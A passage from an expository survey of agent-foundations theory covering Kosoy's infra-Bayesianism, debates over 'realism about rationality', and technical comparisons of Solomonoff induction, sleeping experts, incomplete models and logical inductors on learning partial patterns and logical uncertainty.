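Kosoy prefers this approach partly because AIXI does best on average over its prior but need not do well in any particular environment. Another reason is that putting a time limit on the programs in Solomonoff's prior, as in a speed prior, typically produces an agent that is computable but still intractable. Researchers know efficient methods for worlds with few possible states, but realistic worlds have far too many. Twenty objects with ten states each have 10^20 combinations. Kosoy is therefore looking for a language that builds descriptions of complex worlds out of simple parts, with enough structure for an agent to plan efficiently.

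Kosoy also expects the true environment to usually lie outside a limited agent's hypotheses, for instance because it contains other agents trying to predict that agent. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, she describes her response, infra-Bayesianism. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over the set.

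To handle logical uncertainty, Kosoy gives the agent a computer to experiment with. The agent can run a program and observe the output, much as it can act in the outside world and observe the result. It chooses which program to run as it makes any other decision, and learns from the outputs what to expect from other programs. Running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent can learn about computations by trial and error even if mistakes in the outside world are irreversible. Kosoy thinks logical induction might be useful in such an agent, but that it leaves key questions unanswered on its own. Her design combines beliefs about computations with choices among them, which the earlier theories treat separately.

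One of Kosoy's examples shows why strong regret bounds are hard to get. An agent receives a reward only after it enters a 31-bit password. The password adds only 31 bits to the description of the environment, but finding it takes about a billion attempts on average, so a simple environment can cause enormous regret. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem because it receives the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, while an agent that enters a wrong password learns only that this one was wrong. Kosoy proposes treating the password as random noise, which a good learner needn't discover quickly.

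Planning is also difficult, because if some mistakes are irreversible, finding the policy with the best average result is intractable even for a few small, deterministic environments. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that her agenda leads to a solution to AI alignment, but she says that most of the work is still to be done and that the solution may not arrive in time. In a later update, she added that there were still more open problems ready to work on than researchers available. Her target is more demanding than that of either older theory, and nobody has yet built or specified an agent that reaches it.

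### Doubts about ideal theories

Kosoy and MIRI both assume that a general theory of good reasoning exists and would help people who build AI. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo described this assumption sceptically, calling it "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality* quotes his description of a mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum has an exact definition and follows the same law in planets and billiard balls. An organism's fitness is just as real, but it depends on many details of the organism and its surroundings. If intelligence is like fitness, we may learn very little about actual reasoners from even a perfect theory of an ideal one. In 2020, Ngo restated the disagreement as being about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems that people worry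 about.

Daniel Dewey assessed MIRI's research in 2017 for the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant. He agreed that existing formal accounts of reasoning were incomplete and that mistakes in designing a powerful AI could do serious harm. But he said that AIXI and Solomonoff induction "don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems" (quoted by Rice and Manheim). He also thought the descriptions such research might produce could be too demanding to apply to any practical system.

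Rice and Manheim report two related objections. Rohin Shah expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to support further layers of theory. This objection concerns how much can be built on a theory, so an imprecise theory could still be a useful analogy. According to Jessica Taylor's summary, Paul Christiano thinks the details of good reasoning are probably "messy", in which case there may be no elegant theory to find.

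Some defenders of the research don't rely on the assumption that Ngo criticised. Abram Demski said in 2018 that he didn't believe in a "true rationality" out in the world. He worked on these questions because he was still confused about agency, and making AI safe seemed fairly hopeless while he was so confused. Nate Soares argued in 2017 that a basic understanding of reasoning would help with many kinds of failure at once, including unforeseen ones. MIRI made a similar point with its comparison to building neural networks without probability theory.

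These replies explain why a theory might be useful, but they do not show that the existing theories are. Results since Dewey wrote are mixed. Grau-Moya and colleagues applied a bounded version of Solomonoff's theory to real neural networks, but with little gain on algorithmic tasks. The rules that Hay and colleagues derived for Go are a better example of an ideal theory improving a working program, and they come from a theory that accounted for the use of computation from the start. Dewey's doubt therefore applies more strongly to ideals that account for it only afterwards or not at all.

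Ngo has since changed his mind and now endorses something very close to the view he once called realism about rationality. He thinks researchers should treat subjects such as sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says he believes that "the principles of agency are scale-free", meaning that evidence about economies and societies can improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa. This view is much more hopeful about general theory, but it does not favour Solomonoff induction or logical induction in particular, and the evidence he has in mind comes from economics, sociology and politics.

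## Whether a mixture of complete predictors can learn a partial pattern

A limited reasoner rarely has a correct model of everything she observes, but she may know a reliable rule about part of it. Every program in Solomonoff's mixture has to predict every bit, including the bits such a rule doesn't cover, whereas a trader in a logical inductor can bet only on the sentences its rule covers.

### Trust earned on some bits and spent on others

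Scott Garrabrant gave an example of the difference in the comments on cousin_it's *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (2018), a LessWrong post. In his sequence, every even-numbered bit is a 1 and the odd-numbered bits are uncomputable. Suppose a mixture contains two experts. Expert A predicts every even bit correctly and gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each odd bit. Expert B predicts every odd bit correctly and most of the even bits, but at every fourth even bit it assigns only a 10% probability to a 1.

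Over four pairs of bits, A gives the true sequence a probability of (1/2)^4, or 1/16, because it has to guess the four odd bits. B makes one bad prediction and gives the same sequence a probability of 1/10. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of B by 1.6 every four pairs. If the two start with equal weights, the mixture gives the true bit a probability of about 15% at B's first bad prediction and 13% at the second, and this probability then falls towards 10%. The mixture repeats this mistake forever, although A predicts every even bit correctly.

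To see what goes wrong, suppose the weights are money and A and B have a dollar each. Each must bet all its money, dividing it between 0 and 1 in proportion to its probabilities. They then split the $2 pot in proportion to what each bet on the correct bit. If the first odd bit is a 1, A has bet 50 cents on it and B has bet a dollar, so A finishes with 67 cents and B with $1.33, the same 2-to-1 odds that Bayes' rule gives. A has lost a third of its money on a bit about which it had no opinion, and B can use the gain to offset the loss from its next false claim about an even bit.

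A trader with A's knowledge would not trade on the odd bits. At every fourth even bit, it could buy a share in "this bit is a 1" for about 10 cents and receive a dollar once the bit was known. It would gain about 90 cents each time and never risk more than the price of one share, so it would exploit the market in the sense Garrabrant and colleagues define. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep the price at 10 cents. A trader with B's knowledge can still correct the prices of the odd bits, but after that it earns nothing more from them, so it has no income to cover its losses on the even bits.

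### What protects Solomonoff's mixture

The example depends on B being uncomputable. Solomonoff's mixture contains every program, so if B were a program, the mixture would also contain a program C that copied B's predictions for the odd bits and always predicted a 1 for the even bits. B loses log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, at each bad prediction, while C loses nothing on those bits. Even if C were 20 bits longer than B, it would have more weight than B after B's seventh bad prediction.

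Garrabrant himself wrote that if Solomonoff induction does learn such patterns, it does so because its class of hypotheses is closed under operations like the one that produces C, not because of how it combines the hypotheses. A logical inductor learns the pattern because of how it combines traders, so adding uncomputable traders does not stop it from learning the pattern.

cousin_it replied that the complaint applies to Bayesian reasoning in general, and gave a version that works against any prior P. Take a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the ones that P considers less likely. Then add an expert H that knows the odd bits and treats the even bits as coin flips, and give P and H equal weight. In each pair of bits, H loses a factor of 2 on the even bit and P loses at least a factor of 2 on the odd bit, so P never gets ahead. By the time each even bit is due,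 H has at least two thirds of the weight, and the mixture's probability for a 1 can never rise above 2/3. P might have learned the pattern perfectly well on its own.

cousin_it did not accept this as a reason to abandon Bayes, because he thought any good method should be at least approximately Bayesian. Garrabrant answered that it counts against Bayes only where the prior gives the real world a probability of 0. That is a serious restriction if the subject is physics and the laws of physics are computable. It is much less of one for mathematics, where, as Garrabrant pointed out, no hypothesis in a logical inductor can predict everything correctly.

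Limits on computation also weaken the protection. If a mixture admits only programs up to a certain length and running time, B may just fit within the limits while C, which has to do slightly more, does not. This would take some bad luck, since a program that always predicts a 1 is usually simpler than one that makes an exception at every fourth even bit. But the general worry predates this example. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) described an approach modelled on Solomonoff induction that fails to converge to the right probabilities for the output of a simple program.

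### The theorem on selected bits

In 2004 Hutter asked whether M itself learns partial patterns, and the problem stayed open for some years. He used sequences in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The rule is easy to spot, but Solomonoff's theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires a computable distribution for the whole sequence.

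The problem matters for classification. Suppose the sequence consists of pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by its correct label. There may be a simple rule that maps pictures to labels, but there is probably no simple rule for which picture comes next. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that a version of M learns the labels anyway.

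Their theorem concerns a computable rule f that reads the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. Suppose f makes infinitely many predictions on some sequence and is never wrong. Then, at the places where f predicts, the probability that normalised M gives to the correct bit tends to 1. Normalised M rescales M so that, after a string x, the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1)/(M(x0) + M(x1)). The bits that f does not predict can be anything, even uncomputable.

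The proof takes every program whose output ever breaks the rule and cuts off the output at the first violation, so that the program prints a finite string and stops. Along any infinite sequence, the weight of programs that print exactly the first n bits and stop, divided by the weight of all programs whose output begins with those bits, shrinks to zero as n grows. The weight behind the wrong bit therefore becomes negligible compared with the weight behind the right one.

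Lattimore and colleagues also extended the theorem to rules that give an answer on the sequence that occurs but may run forever on other sequences. In one of their examples, the sequence lists programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. Given unlimited computation, normalised M learns to predict those output bits.

The result fails without normalisation. For some sequence of repeated bits, M's probability for the second bit of each pair does not converge to 1. The missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence ends. The correct bit's probability stays above a fixed positive constant, so one can still use M to predict, though not with growing confidence.

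Lattimore and colleagues left open how fast the errors shrink and whether the theorem holds for random patterns, such as even bits that are 1 in 70% of cases. They also left open whether it holds for a rule that never returns an answer for some bits. For example, a rule that runs each program could correctly predict every 1 in the list of which programs halt, but it would never return an answer for the 0s.

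### How quickly the errors shrink

On the second question, Lattimore and colleagues suggested that the total error might be at most a constant times the complexity of the rule, as it is for a fully computable sequence. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) showed that this is false even for the simple pattern "every even bit is a 0", which is Garrabrant's pattern with 0 and 1 exchanged. For infinitely many lengths N, some string of N bits obeys the pattern and makes normalised M's total error on the even bits at least a constant times log N / (log log N)², so no fixed bound on that error covers every sequence that obeys the pattern.

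The growth is very slow. With logarithms to base 2, the expression is about 1 for a million bits and below 5 for 10^100 bits, before multiplying by the unknown constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also proved that the sum of the squared errors is finite. For a pattern that a k-bit program can check, the sum is at most on the order of k⁴ · 4^k, so each extra bit of program more than quadruples the bound. They don't know whether a much smaller bound holds.

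This result also strengthens the 2011 theorem. The fact about programs that print a string and stop came from an unpublished lemma by Steffen Lempp and three colleagues. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public proof, but their bound doesn't use the lemma. If the squared errors have a finite sum, the errors shrink to zero, so the theorem holds for every rule that always returns an answer.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove their bound with a game between two players, each of whom distributes a total probability of 1 over strings. The first player puts probability on continuations that break the pattern. The second player, who knows the pattern, responds by putting enough probability on sequences that obey it to keep the first player's share small. In the proof, the first player's moves are the successive approximations to M from below. The second player's responses then define another semimeasure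 that a computer can approximate from below. M dominates every semimeasure of that kind, so M also puts enough probability on sequences that obey the pattern to keep the share it gives to violations small.

The same argument explains why Garrabrant's expert B is a problem. If the odd bits are patternless, no program can approximate the enlarged mixture from below, so the second player has no moves to respond to. The correction would be uncomputable, and the mixture might not include it.

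For classification, Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtain a better bound. Their example is learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones, where the classifier is simple but any realistic distribution over films is very complicated. If the distribution takes a billion bits to describe, Solomonoff's original bound on the total squared error is about 350 million, however simple the classifier. The new bound depends only on the classifier. If a k-bit program classifies each film within some fixed computable time limit, the total squared error is at most on the order of k³ · (log k)⁴.

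A different mixture, in which every expert predicts only the labels and takes the films as given, does better still. Its total unsquared error is again at most k ln 2 plus a constant, or about 69 for a 100-bit classifier. AIXI uses such a mixture to predict its perceptions while taking its own actions as given. But someone has to decide beforehand which bits the experts will predict, and all the experts must abstain on the same bits.

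### Patterns in bits that nobody has seen yet

Garrabrant's comment came in a discussion of whether M could be used in place of a logical inductor. In his post of 28 February 2018, cousin_it proposed numbering the sentences of arithmetic and treating the truth of sentence N as the Nth bit of a sequence. A computer would search for proofs in order of length, conditioning the universal prior on bit N being 1 if it proved sentence N and 0 if it refuted it. M gives probability 0 to the set of complete, consistent theories of arithmetic, so it can't be conditioned on one of them being correct, but the proposal only ever conditions on finitely many sentences.

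cousin_it expected the prior to pick up every computable regularity in these bits, however long the proofs were. That would include relations between sentences, such as the rule that B is provable whenever A and "A implies B" are. He thought the resulting probabilities would improve much faster than the proof search.

Vanessa Kosoy asked which theorems he was relying on. She noted that the result of Lattimore and colleagues covers predicting the next bit after seeing all the earlier ones. Suppose a computable rule makes some future bit i equal to a later bit j. The theorem implies that normalised M will predict bit j correctly once it has seen bit i. As far as Kosoy knew, nobody had proved that M gives the two bits the same probability before it sees bit i. A logical inductor does learn such relations between sentences that nobody has settled yet. Kosoy considered the main advantages of logical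 induction to be that it can learn fully general patterns and that it works with limited computation.

cousin_it agreed, and added a retraction to the post. He had assumed that if a prior gives a hypothesis some positive probability, and all the data fit the hypothesis, its probability must approach 1. He then found a simple counterexample. Take an equal mixture of two experts. One expects every even bit to be 0 and the odd bits to be random, and the other expects the reverse. The hypothesis "all even bits are 0" starts with a probability of 1/2. Now feed the mixture nothing but zeros. After each odd bit, the first expert's share drops to 1/3, because it gave that bit a probability of only 1/2. After the next even bit, it returns to 1/2. The mixture gives every even bit a 2/3 probability of being 0, and after a million zeros it is no more confident than it was at the start.

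The counterexample disproves the general principle but doesn't apply to M, because M also contains a short program that prints only zeros, and that program soon gets most of the weight. cousin_it said he would be surprised if the universal prior failed this way on computable hypotheses, but he couldn't find a proof that it doesn't.

Wei Dai made a separate objection that a short program could search through all proofs up to a length such as 10^100, then print a 1 for each sentence it had proved, a 0 for each it had refuted and a random bit for the rest. It would fit all the data that the proposal could supply in practice, so programs like it would end up with almost all the weight. The reasoner would have learned that a proof search could find the answers given vastly more time. cousin_it replied that if the method worked at all, the next step would be a prior that favours fast programs,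 such as the speed prior. Charlie Steiner, who had written the earlier proposal on approximate induction as Manfred, warned that favouring speed alone would favour a table of stored results.

### Experts that are allowed to sleep

One remedy is to let the experts in a mixture abstain. In online learning, an expert that predicts only at certain times is called a sleeping expert. While it sleeps, its share of the mixture's total weight stays the same. If A sleeps through the odd bits in the first example, B can no longer gain weight at A's expense. With equal starting weights, the mixture gives the true bit a probability of 55% at B's first bad prediction. Each bad prediction shifts the odds by a factor of 10 in A's favour, and nothing shifts them back, so the probability rises to 92% at the second and 99% at the third.

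This is still a Bayesian mixture in a sense, because we can turn a sleeping expert into a complete one by having it copy the mixture's own prediction whenever it sleeps. But in Solomonoff's theory, the expert would have to copy M's predictions. A computer can approximate every member of M's class from below, but not M's predictions, so the expert might not belong to the class.

*Sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior* (Chiang and Wyeth) studies a mixture that avoids this difficulty. The mixture belongs to its own class of hypotheses. It uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. The construction comes from *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which is about players who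 must form beliefs about opponents as sophisticated as themselves.

That membership is enough for the mixture to learn a partial pattern quickly. Call the mixture ξ, and let C be the expert that copies ξ on the odd bits and predicts a 1 on the even bits. Because C is in the class, ξ's total loss can exceed C's by at most some constant, say 20 bits. The two have the same loss on the odd bits, and C has no loss on the even bits, so ξ's total loss on the even bits is at most 20 bits. ξ can therefore give the true even bit a probability of 10% or less at most six times. By contrast, the result of Bauwens and Kuznetsov implies that no single constant bounds normalised M's loss on such a pattern for every sequence that obeys it.

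Chiang and Wyeth prove more general bounds for switching between experts. M has a weaker version, in which each expert predicts its own stretch of the sequence without using what came before. They had not proved that M lacks the stronger version, though they thought the 2011 results suggested this.

The reflective mixture is still Bayesian, so cousin_it's construction works against it too. Someone can choose odd bits to which it always assigns the lower probability, add an expert that predicts them correctly, and keep the new mixture's probability for each even bit at 2/3 or below. Repairing this would require enlarging the class again to include experts that copy the new mixture, a step that a market doesn't need.

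### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, had already developed a theory of prediction from partial rules. She was motivated by the idea that an environment may be too complex for any hypothesis to describe in full, yet still have simple features that a good forecast should capture. *a simple explanation of incomplete models* gives the example of a stage magician who flips coins and may be switching between trick coins with any probabilities of heads. An ordinary hypothesis would have to assign a probability to every flip.

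Kosoy represents each hypothesis as a set of probability distributions, as she later did in infra-Bayesianism, and calls the set an incomplete model. For example, the rule that each even bit repeats the previous odd bit becomes the set of all distributions that obey the rule, whatever they imply about the odd bits. Her main theorem is that for any countable list of these models, some forecaster's predictions converge, with probability 1, to agreement with every model on the list that the environment satisfies. This holds even if the environment chooses its unconstrained bits in response to the forecasts.

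The forecaster is a market like LIA's. Each incomplete model has gamblers who place bets that are profitable if the model is true. Since the market limits every gambler's winnings, the forecasts' violations of a true model must tend to zero. This argument still holds when more models are added, whereas a single extra expert can ruin a Bayesian mixture's forecasts.

If we care only about the next observation, the repeated-bits example is a case of sleeping experts, but incomplete models can express more. With four possible observations numbered 0 to 3, a model can predict that the next one will be odd without predicting whether it will be 1 or 3. With three possible observations, another model can specify only that each always has a probability of at least 10%. That is true of any process seen through a sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time. The theorem also covers the case that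 Kosoy raised with cousin_it. Her forecaster learns to assign a high probability to two bits a fixed distance ahead being equal, before it has seen either.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* applies the same idea to agents that must act as well as predict, and gives "every other bit is a 0" as a property they could learn without learning the whole environment. For prediction, a forecaster without any formal logic can use partial rules as the trader does, although Kosoy achieves this by replacing the Bayesian mixture with a market. Her theorem ignores the time needed to compute the forecasts and gives no rate of convergence. It is also weaker than Bayesian learning in one respect, because her forecaster needs to know in advance roughly how far ahead its predictions have to be reliable, while a Bayesian who has learned the true distribution can forecast reliably arbitrarily far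 ahead.

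## Whether logical induction already contains Solomonoff's prediction of observations

The market in a logical inductor can also price sentences about observations. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market's limiting prices predict any sequence of bits at least as well as Solomonoff's predictor M, up to a constant. If only the limiting prices matter, a theory of reasoning about logic already includes inference from observations, and an agent with that theory would not need Solomonoff's as well.

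### Observations as sentences that the axioms leave open

Garrabrant and colleagues add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, where b₁ means that the first observed bit is a 1. The symbols don't appear in the axioms, so they can't be proved or disproved. The string 01101 becomes the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅", and P∞(01101) is the limit of the probabilities that the logical inductor assigns to this sentence over time. After a string x, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is P∞(x1)/P∞(x), just as it is M(x1)/M(x) in Solomonoff induction. If P∞(01101) is 0.04 and P∞(011011) is 0.03, the probability of a 1 after 01101 is 75%. Because the limiting probabilities are coherent, P∞(x0) and P∞(x1) add up to P∞(x), whereas M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x).

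Nothing so far ensures that these predictions are accurate. A market could give every string of n bits a price of 2^−n. These prices are coherent and no theorem would contradict them, but the market would learn nothing from the bits it observed. After a million 1s, it would still assign a probability of 1/2 that the next bit is 1. The criterion therefore has to exclude such prices on other grounds.

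### Why open sentences keep a positive price

A logical inductor's price for a sentence can't approach 0 unless the axioms refute the sentence. This is because a trader can exploit the market without ever collecting, since its shares are valued in every world not yet ruled out. Suppose that the axioms do not refute φ, but its price falls towards 0. A trader with one dollar spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it drops below 1/4, and so on. After ten purchases it has spent just under a dollar and holds at least ten shares, which are worth at least $10 in any world where φ is true. Some such world always remains, so the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while it risks only a dollar, and a logical inductor can't be exploited in this way.

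This result is called non-dogmatism. If the axioms do not refute φ, then P∞(φ) is above 0, and if they do not prove φ, then P∞(φ) is below 1. Non-dogmatism is a version of Cromwell's rule, which warns against probabilities of 0 and 1 because no evidence can change them under Bayes' theorem. Logical inductors obey the rule only in the limit. If every price were set to 0 on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor, because traders can win only a finite amount from one day of bad prices.

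Non-dogmatism covers one sentence at a time, but a theory may have infinitely many axioms. If each axiom had an independent probability of one half, the first n would all hold with probability 2^−n, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. Uniform non-dogmatism rules this out. If a computer can list a sequence of sentences that are consistent with one another and with the inductor's own axioms, their limiting probabilities all stay above some fixed positive number. Taking the nth sentence to be "the first n axioms of the theory all hold" gives the whole theory a positive probability.

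The proof uses a series of trading strategies. The first buys up to four shares in sentences on the list, paying less than 25 cents for each. The second buys up to 16 at less than 1/16 of a dollar each, the third up to 64 at less than 1/64, and so on. Each strategy spends less than a dollar. If the limiting prices came arbitrarily close to 0, every strategy would get all its shares. One trader can combine the strategies by making half of the first one's trades, a quarter of the second's, an eighth of the third's, and so on. This trader risks at most a dollar in total, but in a world where every listed sentence is true, its holdings from the successive strategies are worth $2, $4, $8 and so on, without limit.

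The theorem excludes the market that priced every n-bit string at 2^−n. The sentences "the first n bits are all 1" form a list of this kind, so their prices can't fall below some positive number. The same is true of the prices for the first n bits of any sequence that a program can print. If those prices never fall below 1/1,000, the total loss is at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence runs.

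The Occam bounds relate the size of these prices to simplicity. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence φ and stops. For some positive constant C and every φ that the axioms do not refute,

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^−κ(φ),

and the price of a sentence they do not prove stays at least as far below 1. The proof uses a trader that buys up to ten shares of φ when each costs less than a tenth of 2^−κ(φ). With a κ of 20 bits, ten shares cost less than a millionth of a dollar and are worth $10 if φ is true. The values 2^−κ(φ) for all sentences add up to at most 1, so a dollar is enough for every sentence at once. The trader can't compute κ(φ), but it can search for ever shorter programs, and the price it is willing to pay rises as it finds them.

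### Dominating M

The Occam bounds do not yet match M. A program that prints the sentence "the first n bits are all 0" and stops must specify n, which takes about 20 bits for a typical n near a million. In M, a single program that prints 0s forever contributes the same weight for every n.

Garrabrant and colleagues close the gap with a trader that knows how to approximate M. They prove that for some positive constant C and every finite string x,

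P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x).

The trader runs programs in parallel to approximate M(x) from below. It buys a share in "the sequence begins with x" whenever the price is less than a twentieth of the weight it has found so far. This weight never exceeds M(x), so the trader always pays less than a twentieth of M(x). If the bits were drawn from M, each dollar spent would buy shares worth at least $20 on average, so 50 cents' worth of purchases would be worth at least $10 on average. An average can't exceed the largest value, so some sequence of bits makes the trader's shares worth at least $10. The axioms exclude no sequence, so that sequence occurs in an open world. The trader has risked at most a dollar. If P∞ did not dominate M, similar traders could reach any target, and a combination of them would exploit the market.

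Logical inductors include Solomonoff's predictions because the traders include programs that can approximate M. Empirical inference comes from considering every efficient program, not from anything special about logic. The same brute-force generality makes LIA so slow.

Dominance gives P∞ a version of Solomonoff's error bound, with the limit on total loss larger by log₂(1/C) bits. For a 100-bit environment, if C were 2^−50, the limit on total squared error would rise from about 35 to 52. But the theorem doesn't give a value for C. In LIA, C depends partly on how early the relevant trader appears on TradingFirm's list. If it is the 100th trader and has a budget of $1, LIA's construction only guarantees that its winnings stay below about $10^31, so C could be extremely small.

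### What M leaves out

M does not dominate P∞. For any constant C, there is a string x such that P∞(x) is more than C times M(x). Garrabrant and colleagues show this using sequences with one bit for each computer program. The bit must be 1 if the program prints a 1 and halts, and 0 if it prints a 0 and halts. If the program does anything else, the bit can be 0 or 1.

No computer can produce such a sequence. If one could, we could write a program that looked up its own bit and printed the opposite. But a computer can list the requirements by running every program in parallel and recording each output as it appears. The requirements are consistent, so by uniform non-dogmatism P∞ gives a positive probability to all of them being met together.

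M gives the sequences that meet the requirements a total probability of 0. Suppose it gave them 5%. Then for some length k, the k-bit strings that meet the requirements so far would have a total probability of at most 6%. To find a correct nth bit, a computer could approximate M until it had found a total probability of 4% on continuations of those strings that reach the nth bit, then choose the value with more of that probability. If this value were wrong, at least 2% would be on sequences that break the requirements. That would leave at most 4% of the 6% for sequences that meet them, which contradicts the assumed 5%. The computer would therefore get every bit right, which we know is impossible.

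For the same reason, we can't turn M into a logical reasoner by conditioning it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic one at a time. As in cousin_it's retracted proposal, let bit N be the truth of the Nth sentence. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, because it has a separate induction axiom for each property of numbers. A sequence that satisfies all of them and the rules of logic is a complete extension of arithmetic, meaning a consistent theory that contains the axioms and settles every sentence. If M gave complete extensions a positive total probability, a machine fed coin flips would sometimes print one, and the majority method would give a program that always printed one. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a program.

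M's probability that the first n axioms and their consequences all hold must therefore go to 0 as n grows. The probability of φ given those axioms is a ratio of two numbers that both go to 0, so it need not converge. It could be 0.0009/0.001, or 90%, for one n and 0.000001/0.00001, or 10%, for a larger n. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that these conditional probabilities may misbehave.

P∞ avoids the problem because the denominator, the joint probability of the axioms, has a positive limit. If that probability falls to 2%, and the joint probability of the axioms and φ falls to 1.5%, the probability of φ given the axioms approaches 75%. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that conditioning a logical inductor on an efficiently computable list of sentences, adding one each day, gives another logical inductor, provided the sentences are consistent with its theory. So one can start with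 an inductor that has only the laws of logic and condition it on Peano arithmetic.

Strict dominance adds little for predicting computable environments, because M's total error in them is already finite. It matters if the observations, such as a stream of correct verdicts on arithmetical sentences, obey constraints that a computer can list but no program can fully satisfy.

### Comparing the limits

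Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical inductors as a computable approximation to a probability distribution that dominates M. A computer can also calculate an approximation to M on any given day, but the usual contrast compares an inductor's prices on a given day with the final values of M, which makes inductors sound more computable than Solomonoff's theory. Comparing the limits of both leads to a different conclusion, using the results for M from *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

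| Quantity | How a computer can approach it |
|---|---|
| M(x) | From below, so every approximation is a guaranteed minimum |
| M's predictions, M(x1)/M(x) | In the limit, without a guaranteed minimum or maximum |
| Normalised M and its predictions | In the limit, without a guaranteed minimum or maximum |
| M without programs that print only a finite string | Not even in the limit, for some universal machines |
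| P∞ and its predictions | In the limit, without a guaranteed minimum or maximum |

Normalised M is also a true probability distribution that a computer can approach in the limit, and it dominates M because it is at least as large as M for every string. Logical inductors therefore have no advantage over it in this respect.

The proof that no computer can approach M's predictions from below uses the repeated-bits example of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. Suppose a computer could. Then it could also approach from below the predictions of a predictor that copies M on the odd bits and always predicts a repeat on the even bits. M would dominate this predictor, so M's total loss on the even bits would be finite on any sequence of repeated bits. But there is such a sequence on which M's probability for the correct even bit falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often, which makes that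 total loss infinite.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no other coherent set of beliefs about arithmetic can do better than P∞ in this respect. If a computer could approach such probabilities from below, it could also approach them from above, because the probability of φ is 1 minus that of its negation, so it could compute them to any accuracy. It could then go through the sentences, adding each one or its negation, whichever kept the probability of the whole list positive, and produce a complete extension of arithmetic.

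Researchers disagree about whether a limit-computable ideal is useful. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* treats limit-computability as the minimum for a useful ideal, because one can stop the program at any time and use its current answer. Mercier and colleagues think such an answer is useless, since nobody can tell how close it is or whether it is too high or too low. They accept that statisticians also rely on results about limits, but point out that statisticians know something about how fast their estimates converge. This objection applies equally to the predictions of M and P∞. It makes the dominance theorem less relevant to practice, because the theorem compares two ideals that no reasoner could consult.

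### Observations on a particular day

The dominance theorem doesn't establish how well the prices Pₙ that a reasoner has on day n predict the next bit. These prices can even imply impossible conditional probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that, on day 17, prices ψ at 1 cent but "φ and ψ" at 12 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives φ a probability of 1,200% conditional on ψ, which their definition caps at 100%.

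"Logical Induction" suggests using observations more directly, by having the deductive process output them alongside theorems. Some symbols could stand for bits in a webcam image and others for sentences of arithmetic, so that one market would learn about both. The paper leaves the details to later work.

Suppose a program can write out the webcam's bits in polynomial time, and the deductive process announces each bit after the market has priced it. The true sentences about successive bits then form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. By an earlier theorem, provability induction, the market's price on day n for the correct nth bit approaches $1 as n grows. This guarantee applies to the prices the reasoner actually has, but it covers only environments that are fast to compute, much like the guarantees for speed priors. For a slower environment, the reasoner has only the result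 about P∞.

Random observations are also a difficulty, because the deductive process must be computable and so can't output the results of real coin flips. P∞ can still assign probabilities to those results, and Garrabrant and colleagues say one can build an inductor that receives a random bit each day, but they don't develop the idea.

### Certainty about universal laws

Non-dogmatism also prevents a logical inductor from becoming certain of some general laws, even when it believes every instance. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove of each particular proof that it does not end in "0=1", but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove the general law that no proof does. The price of each instance therefore approaches $1, while the price of the law converges to a value below $1. This violates Gaifman's requirement that a reasoner approach certainty in a general law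 as it sees all the instances.

It can fail for laws about observations too. Suppose the probability that the first n ravens are all black falls towards 10% as n grows, and the law "every raven is black" has a probability of 8%. The other 2% belongs to worlds where some raven that isn't black has an extra "number" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. The axioms of arithmetic can't rule out such numbers. After enough black ravens, the probability that the next one is black approaches 100%, but the probability of the law approaches only 8/10, or 80%. This doesn't make the predictions worse, and M predicts observations without assigning a probability to any sentence that states the law, so a logical inductor loses nothing relative to M.

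Requiring certainty would also cause problems. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) notes that Gaifman's condition is inconsistent with giving every satisfiable sentence a positive probability, though it is compatible with a weaker version of that rule. Mercier and colleagues prove that in arithmetic, coherent probabilities that meet the condition must give every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Simple calculations get the right probabilities because arithmetic proves or refutes them. The condition then fixes the probability of each general statement from its instances, and does the same in turn for statements with more quantifiers. A reasoner with these probabilities would be certain whether the twin prime conjecture is true, but no formula of arithmetic could define its beliefs, so no computer could approximate them.

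Seeking certainty about only the simplest laws, those whose instances a computer can check one by one, also has a drawback. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in a 2013 report, which MIRI released in 2014, that if a computable reasoner approaches certainty in every true law of this kind and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences of the next level of complexity. These sentences have the form "for every n there is an m such that ...", as does the twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number there is another pair of twin primes.

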